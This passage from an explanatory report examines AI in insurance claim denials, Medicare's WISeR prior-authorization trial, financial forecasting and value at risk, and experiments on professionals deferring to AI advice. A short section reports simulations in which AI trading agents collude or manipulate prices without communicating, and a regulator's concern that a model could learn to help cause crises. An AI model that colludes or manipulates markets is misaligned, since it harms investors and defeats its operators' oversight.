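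The Kentucky case against Humana is at a similar stage. Humana argued that the patients had to complete the Medicare appeal process before suing. In August 2025 the judge let them pursue claims, including fraud and breach of contract, based on Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used AI in coverage decisions, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025). The plaintiffs had until 25 June 2026 to ask for class certification but told the court in May that they needed more time, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

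The Cigna case is still going. The "Order of Dismissal" of 13 August 2026 in Georgetown Law's list of court filings removed only one plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas. He and Cigna had agreed to end his part in the case and gave no reason. Their *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) does not affect the claims of the two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, or those of the proposed class.

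In March 2025 the judge had already narrowed the Cigna case by removing three of the six original plaintiffs and dismissing the main claim, which was for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's lawyers, the judge found that the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover their claims or prohibited a system like PxDx.

The surviving parts of the lawsuit concern how Cigna made its decisions. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna broke its duty to them under US employee-benefit law, which limits the damages that patients can win, and that it broke a California law requiring a licensed physician to decide what is medically necessary. They could win on these points even if a careful doctor would have denied the same claims.

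On 24 August 2026 the plaintiffs and Cigna asked the judge for about two more weeks to question a Cigna witness. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) notes that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that lawyers in a similar case in Connecticut are sharing the witness interviews. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask for class certification on 29 October 2026, and the last written arguments on it would be due in March 2027. The evidence on how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim may therefore not come out in court for some time.

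### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare rarely requires doctors to get approval in advance, known as prior authorization. In 2023 this requirement applied to less than 1% of its spending on outpatient and similar services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 kinds of service that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy and skin substitutes, and runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031.

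CMS hired six technology companies, one for each state, and invited them to use AI. A request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor decides whether to ask for approval. A doctor who doesn't ask can still treat the patient, but the claim then faces a review afterwards, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025).
2. The company's software helps to assess whether the request meets Medicare's rules.
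3. A human clinician has to review the case before the company can deny it.
4. The company sends its decision. New Jersey's contractor was supposed to do this within three days.
5. The patient can appeal against a denial.

Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive only the cost of their reviews. To discourage wrong denials, CMS takes back the payment for any case the patient wins on appeal, and it pays less to companies that score badly on quality.

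Taking back the payment is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $60 for each denied injection, 5% of wrongly denied patients appeal, and 90% of them win. The company loses the $60 in 4.5% of wrong denials, so it still earns an average of $57.30 for each one. These figures are invented, and WISeR patients may appeal more often than Cigna's. The quality scores could be a stronger deterrent, but only if they measure whether denials were correct.

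### Complaints and the official reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes for the EFF that the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports that the lawsuit uncovered 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials doesn't show whether they were wrong, and a single long wait may not be typical.

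Some of the clearest evidence comes from CMS itself, in letters it sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson quotes from them:

- In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients by late February, as far as CMS could tell.
- In Washington, Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
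- In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for requests was still not working on 5 February, a month after it should have opened, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. Most of these failures concern paperwork, and the letters don't show whether clinicians deferred to the software. Only the complaint about Virtix Health's denials comes close to addressing that question.

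Delays can still hurt patients. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection because he learned only during his first trip that he needed approval.

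Officials defend the trial as a way to save money and protect patients from unsafe or unneeded care. Before it began, a CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that WISeR and the government's effort to get private insurers to cut back on prior authorization "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars". CMS took some of the complaints seriously enough to warn the companies. In July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines against ending the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a spending bill that would cut off the trial's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

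### WISeR's first results

In October 2026 Neprash and Barnett published a study of the first six months in the medical journal *JAMA*. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the changes in how often patients had each kind of service:

| Service | Six WISeR states | Other states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
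| Other services in the trial | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

Relative to the other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other services in the trial by about 20%. Use of the services that CMS left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the declines. The data include patients who aren't in Medicare and didn't need approval, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

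The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned to write requests that the companies would approve. Part of the early fall may also have been only delay. If a company's backlog made a patient wait from March until May, the injection would count in the second quarter instead of the first. Data for a full year should help to separate delayed care from avoided care.

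Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. Their study also can't show what AI contributed, because any approval requirement discourages some doctors from requesting approval. To measure AI's effect, CMS would have to randomly assign requests to clinicians with and without the software, then compare their speed, denial rates and the share of their denials that an independent doctor would uphold.

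### The case for automation

Insurers' best argument for automating decisions is speed. When software immediately approves a correctly coded claim, the doctor gets paid sooner, and when it immediately approves a prior authorization request, the patient gets treated sooner. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, accept that AI could speed up access to care but worry about inappropriate denials.

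Automation can also make decisions more consistent, because two patients with the same codes get the same answer whichever doctor is on duty. But if the list omits a diagnosis for which a test is useful, the software will mark the claim of every patient with that diagnosis for denial.

Insurers and officials also want to reduce waste, which makes up about a quarter of US healthcare spending, according to an estimate cited by CMS. Unneeded procedures can harm patients as well as cost money. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that a denial with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less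 than a full review would have cost.

For cheap tests like this, the realistic alternative to PxDx was therefore to pay every claim, and members would have shared the cost through higher premiums. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. That is true when a denial is correct, but a patient who is wrongly denied pays the whole bill. Cigna predicted a "negative customer experience" in its presentation on the nerve test.

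Speed is also a much better reason to automate approvals than denials. Wrongly approving a claim for a blood test costs the insurer a few hundred dollars, which it can afford more easily than most patients can if the claim is wrongly denied. Before denying a claim, Cigna could ask the doctor's office whether it had left out a diagnosis. This would cost far less than a full review and would catch some of the mistakes that a medical director can't see from the codes, though some offices might just choose whichever code gets the claim paid.

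## Financial forecasts, trading and investment advice

Traders and fund managers soon see whether a forecast came true, unlike an insurer's medical director, who rarely learns that a denial was wrong, because few patients appeal. But they can learn little from a single result, because even very good market forecasts are often wrong. A model that correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 53% of days could be worth a lot of money, yet over a year of 250 trading days it has about a one-in-five chance of being right on no more than half of them. Its users have to decide how far to trust it even though they see it fail almost every other day.

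### What a forecasting model predicts

Financial firms use models to forecast several things:

- A return is the percentage gain or loss on an investment over a period, such as the next hour or the next year.
- Volatility is how widely returns vary around their average, usually measured as a standard deviation.
- A loss forecast estimates how much a portfolio could lose in bad conditions.
- An earnings forecast estimates a company's future profit.

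Developers typically fit a price-prediction model by minimizing the average squared gap between its predictions and past prices. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), this works best in markets such as shares and currencies, which have plenty of good historical data. Trading firms and hedge funds mostly build these models themselves, using anything from simple regressions to neural networks. Their experiments so far suggest that no single technique is best for every task and that newer techniques don't consistently beat older strategies.

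A firm needs more than a forecast to decide on a trade. Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise by 0.3% tomorrow, and buying and selling it costs 0.1%. The expected gain is 0.2%, but if the share's daily volatility is 2%, the loss on an ordinary bad day would be many times larger than that gain. The firm therefore adds rules about how much to buy, how long to hold it and how much risk to take across all its investments.

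### Why a good back-test can fail

Before using a model, firms back-test it, which means running it on past data as if it had been trading at the time. A developer might train a model on data from 2010 to 2019, test it on 2020, then add 2020 to the training data and test it on 2021. For the test to be fair, the model must use only information available to traders at the time. A database that leaves out companies that have since gone bankrupt, for example, makes past investments look safer than they were.

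Even a fair test can mislead a developer who runs it too often. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 rules for predicting whether the market will rise or fall each month, and every rule is no better than a coin toss. By luck, about 19 will be right in at least ten of 12 months. A developer who picks one of these will have an impressive back-test and a rule that will probably be right in about six of the next 12 months. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model or its developer learns chance patterns in past data that won't recur. Holding back some data for a final test helps only if the developer doesn't use it repeatedly.

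A model can also learn a real pattern that stops holding when conditions change. The Bank of England warns that neural networks can behave unexpectedly when markets become much more or less volatile than in their training data. Many markets have too little good data to cover the rare conditions in which firms most need a reliable forecast.

Traders can destroy a pattern by trading on it. If a share reliably rises on Fridays, people will buy it on Thursday, and the rise will move to Thursday or disappear. Medical imaging software doesn't have this problem, because a tumour doesn't change when a program learns to recognise it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 patterns that researchers had reported as predicting share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication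 than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned about the patterns from the research.

### Value at risk

Banks and funds often summarise their possible losses in one number, value at risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of about zero, the formula is:

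VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × value of the portfolio

In a bell curve, 1% of results fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A $10 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% therefore has a one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) of $233,000. Its owner should expect a larger loss on two or three trading days a year.

VaR leaves out how much larger those losses might be. A firm can also calculate VaR without assuming a bell curve, by working out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 days. The 99% VaR is then the loss that only the five worst days exceeded. Suppose that it is $233,000 for both of these portfolios (the figures are invented):

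| | Losses on the five worst days | Average of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portfolio A | $240,000, $250,000, $260,000, $280,000, $300,000 | $266,000 |
| Portfolio B | $240,000, $400,000, $900,000, $2 million, $5 million | $1.7 million |

Portfolio B might belong to a fund that sells insurance against market crashes. Such a fund earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a very large amount. The average in the last column, called expected shortfall, shows the difference, but only if the 500 days include a crash.

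VaR also depends on volatility staying the same. If the first portfolio's volatility doubles to 2%, the portfolio will lose more than $233,000 on about one day in eight. A one-day figure is also of little use to a firm with a position so big that it would take weeks to sell.

Firms back-test value at risk (VaR) by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. This takes a long time to expose a bad model. If losses exceed a 99% VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model has about a 44% chance of passing a one-year test that allows up to four such days.

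### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. The trades came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of its London traders, the "London Whale" because the positions were so large.

That January, the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million. Management temporarily raised the bank's limit while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that at the end of the month the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. Over the first quarter, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May the bank went back to the old model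 and restated the office's average VaR for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but divided it by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave 4.8% (10 ÷ 210) instead of 9.5% (10 ÷ 105). The task force concluded that this mistake had probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the VaR. It also found that the office had pressed for quick approval, and it saw some evidence that the model's reviewers had hurried as a result.

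Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss. According to the Senate subcommittee, a risk manager in the office had dismissed that model's results as "garbage". One close match doesn't prove that the model was good, but the office rejected this evidence for stopping while accepting the model that let it keep trading.

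Automation bias is a poor explanation for what happened, because the office was willing to doubt a model when it disliked the result. It is also unclear whether a correct VaR would have prevented the losses. The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and managers who had already raised one limit might have raised it again.

### Who makes the decision

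Some trading systems act alone within limits that people set in advance. A firm might let a program buy up to $5 million of a company's shares and stop it for the day if it loses $100,000. People can't review orders that take a fraction of a second, so they use their judgement to choose the limits and notice when something is wrong. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened but had not acted on them.

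In other firms, a model gives an analyst or a fund manager a forecast to use, adjust or ignore. A model's estimate of $2.40 a share in earnings may not account for a factory that has just burned down, and an analyst who knows about the fire can lower the figure. This arrangement is closest to a radiologist reading a scan with AI support.

Savers also get automated advice directly, from services that choose a portfolio for them and often carry out the trades. Those who accept the recommendation are usually amateurs with no forecast of their own to compare it with.

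The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial conduct regulator, surveyed firms about AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results, published in October, for the 105 firms that answered in full:

| What the agents do | Share of firms using them |
| --- | --- |
| Support a person's decisions | 80% |
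| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The most common kinds of these agents help with coding and office work, and most agents have nothing to do with trading. At most 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to within a year. Ordinary trading algorithms, which follow fixed rules and may use a machine-learning forecast, have been common for years, so trades made without agents are not necessarily placed by hand.

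JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. But a firm can keep the final decision and still defer to whoever built its software. In the same UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe.

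### Why people both shun and prefer algorithms

In the algorithm-aversion experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose the model's forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but half believed that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

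weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

In the experiment, people gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone moved 45% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. For example, an analyst who first expected earnings of $2.00 a share and then saw a model's forecast of $2.40 would settle on $2.18.

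The main difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether participants saw the model's results, and those who hadn't seen them often bet on the model too. People seem to expect an algorithm to be good, then judge it harshly when it errs. Logg and colleagues also found that people chose an algorithm's estimate less often when the alternative was their own estimate instead of a stranger's.

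Both conditions favour aversion in finance, where professionals constantly watch their models fail and usually have a forecast of their own. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Most of the other participants in both sets of experiments were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks, and their bonuses were tiny compared with a trader's, so these results only suggest how fund managers would behave.

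### When adjusting a forecast helps

Some of the best evidence on overriding forecasts comes from companies that predict product sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figure. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

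Planners probably need a specific reason, such as a cancelled order, to make a large adjustment, but they may make a small one simply because they want to contribute. Similarly, people in the lending studies did best when they had information that the software lacked.

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues trained an AI program on company reports and data about industries and the economy. It predicted share returns better than most analysts did. Analysts did better on companies in financial distress and those whose value lay in things like patents and brands, where knowledge of the business matters more. Forecasts that combined the program's data with the analysts' predictions were better than the program's own and had fewer extreme errors. But the researchers combined the two with a formula, so the analysts had no chance to defer to the program or override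 it. An analyst who saw the program's forecast first might have copied it and contributed less to the combined forecast.

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues estimated how much hedge funds relied on AI by measuring how closely their trades matched information that ChatGPT could extract from companies' calls with investors. After ChatGPT's launch in 2022, funds that adopted AI earned 2–4 percentage points more a year than other funds, after adjustment for risk. The method doesn't show how managers used the advice, and the funds that adopted early also had more staff with AI skills. If other funds catch up, competition may remove the advantage, as it did with the published patterns.

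### Automated advice for savers

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, usually asks how long a saver plans to invest and how they feel about losses. It turns the answers into a measure of risk aversion and then picks a mix of investments. A textbook formula for the share of savings to put in stocks is:

share in stocks = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × volatility²)

The extra return is what stocks are expected to earn above a safe investment. If that is 5% a year, volatility is 18% and the saver's risk aversion is 3, the formula gives a stock allocation of 51%. If the firm lowers its forecast of the extra return to 4%, the allocation for the same saver falls to 41%. The advice depends on a forecast that the saver may never see and that even experts can't make precisely.

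In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a similar tool at an Indian brokerage. The tool compared a client's shares with a recommended portfolio, and the client could accept the necessary trades with a click. Clients who had owned fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely. Their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who had owned more than ten stocks traded more and did no better on average.

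The tool also weakened some common bad habits, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping ones that have fallen, but didn't eliminate them. Clients chose whether to use it, and those who did were already more active investors. To reduce the resulting bias, the researchers compared clients who took a call from the brokerage about the tool and started using it with clients who had missed the call.

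Clients with only a few stocks seem to have been right to defer to the tool, even if they couldn't judge its recommendation. The extra trades brought no clear benefit to the other clients, though a brokerage that charges by the trade has a reason to recommend them anyway.

### When many firms trade alike

Shared software made mortgage lending in different counties move together over several years. In financial markets, the same thing can happen within hours.

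Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, with a daily volatility of 1%. Each has a one-day 99% VaR of $23.3 million and a limit of $25 million. If volatility rises to 1.5%, each fund's VaR rises to about $35 million, and each has to sell about $285 million of bonds to get back under its limit. One fund could perhaps sell that much without affecting the price much. But if all ten sell at once, for a total of $2.85 billion, the price falls, volatility rises again and the funds have to sell more. Each fund is following a sensible rule that doesn't require AI.

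In August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered heavy losses within days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) argued that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, which caused losses at other funds that held the same shares and forced them to sell too. They inferred this by simulating a simple trading strategy, since they couldn't see the funds' accounts.

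More recently, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, reported that hedge funds with large borrowings were following similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. The Bank's market contacts suggested that funds cutting back these positions had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effect on other markets was limited, and the Bank did not attribute the similar trading to AI.

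The danger that AI will make firms trade alike is still hypothetical. In 2025 the Bank of England said that firms relying on the same few models or data sets might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It added that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that help cause one. But it also said that AI could help funds manage their risks better, and that more customised portfolios could make investors less alike.

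Officials have since looked for signs that this is happening. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. Firms held back partly because they thought its unpredictability outweighed the likely gains. The committee, which watches for threats to the UK's financial system, expected the risk to grow. In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. By November the committee still saw only limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

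Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that month that trading agents could also collude, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The support for this comes from simulations. In one by researchers at the Wharton School, programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building another simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers run by language models with ones that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. A simulation can show that a certain design leads to herding, but real firms may choose other designs, and they compete with people who would profit from predictable herding.

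A committee of the UK Parliament accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the accusation, citing the Bank's surveys, simulations and work on scenarios. By June, Breeden was also raising the possibility of a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash, and said that involving a person in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. A market-wide stop would halt the faulty programs, but it would also prevent firms from selling when they urgently needed to for unrelated reasons.

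## Why professionals defer, and which safeguards have been tested

A market-wide trading halt can limit the damage from faulty software without anyone judging its individual recommendations. Hospitals, lenders and insurers usually rely on a person to judge them, and that person often accepts wrong advice. Experiments have found that people accept more wrong advice when checking it takes more effort, and that seeing the software's answer first can make them more likely to follow it. The evidence that rare feedback and employers' targets also cause deference is mostly indirect.

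Some of the safeguards researchers have tested make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but the trials with professionals don't yet show that any of them does so without also making people reject more correct advice.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of being right. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer didn't change how often people accepted a wrong one. In difficult mazes, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the explanation took much less work than solving the maze alone. Explanations also helped more when they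 were easier to understand.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted emissions figures from tables in company reports, with suggestions from an AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably.

The evidence for this cause comes from experiments, but the participants were lay people doing simple tasks. Professionals face the same choice, but their mistakes can have far worse consequences than losing a small bonus.

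### Experience of a tool that is usually right

The more accurate a tool is, the less often checking it reveals a mistake. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI program gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. If a thorough check took two minutes, a pathologist who checked every prediction would spend almost an hour and a half for each mistake found. A busy pathologist who knew this might reasonably check less.

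The claim that long experience of good advice has this effect rests partly on inference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less afterwards, but these don't show how years of good advice affect a doctor.

The pathologists in the lung trial resisted most of the program's mistakes. The researchers counted 12 readings in which adopting a wrong prediction did harm, a tenth of all the wrong predictions. The rate could be higher if it excluded readings the pathologists would have got wrong anyway. Even so, they seem to have handled wrong advice much better than the radiologists in the German mammography experiment, although the tasks were very different.

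### Limited time and attention

Experiments give mixed support to the most obvious explanation for deference, which is lack of time. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts relied more on the AI's estimates when they had only ten seconds per image, but did not make harmful switches more often. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some of the older experiments that Rosbach's team cites and reduced it in others. Researchers have also found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, so divided attention isn't necessary for it.

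### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first figure or answer they see. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In another study they cite, general practitioners moved their estimates of a patient's cancer risk an average of 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

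A shift of this size isn't necessarily a mistake. If a doctor's estimate and the software's are equally good and independent, moving halfway towards the software's estimate is usually sensible. Researchers can separate anchoring from sensible use of advice by changing the order in which people see the information.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion straight away. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians who also saw an explanation written by a language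 model, the share rose by 19 points.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, probably because people who follow an AI more closely also benefit more when it is right.

### Rare feedback and employers' targets

Many professionals, including loan officers and insurers' doctors, seldom learn that they accepted a wrong recommendation. People would probably check more if they heard about more of their mistakes, but this is an inference. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the result after every patient and still trusted meaningless labels, so feedback may not help unless it also shows people what to compare.

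In one of the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. The workplace evidence on incentives is weaker. The 1% target at Humana is only alleged, and the Chinese lender made other changes around the time it began to judge its officers partly on defaults. Fear of being sued could also make a doctor more or less likely to follow software.

Some of these causes would also lead people to accept wrong advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under either label. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that misleading information does damage whatever its source, and suggests that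 warning doctors only about AI would address only part of the problem.

### Explanations

If people could see why software made a recommendation, they might notice when its reasoning was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians had to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen or build-up of carbon dioxide, had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

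| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 75.9% correct | 77.4% correct |
| Biased model | 61.7% correct | 63.9% correct |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the explanations raised it again by only about two, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many of them may not have been looking for such bias.

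The skin-image study by Xu and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared different kinds of explanation. Lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole:

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

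The explanations persuaded people without helping them tell right advice from wrong. They still raised average accuracy more than predictions alone did, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If people kept following right and wrong advice at the rates seen here, explanations would raise average accuracy more than predictions alone for any AI that was wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked, even though they made people worse at handling the AI's mistakes.

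Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against their training. That may be true, but the physicians' task was also much harder than the lay people's. Without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could hardly reduce their accuracy. The result doesn't show that they would resist wrong advice about conditions they usually recognise.

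Seeing a language model's explanation did help the physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy. This is useful because doctors who know when they are unsure can ask a specialist.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

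Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to find errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses had the worst effect, as radiologists accepted 80% of the wrong top suggestions that came with a wrong explanation.

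In two other studies, AI predictions helped clinicians but explanations added no clear benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations.

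The maze experiments suggest that an explanation reduces deference if checking it is much easier than doing the task. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction, but the doctor still has to judge whether that part shows pneumonia, which is most of the task.

### Warnings and confidence signals

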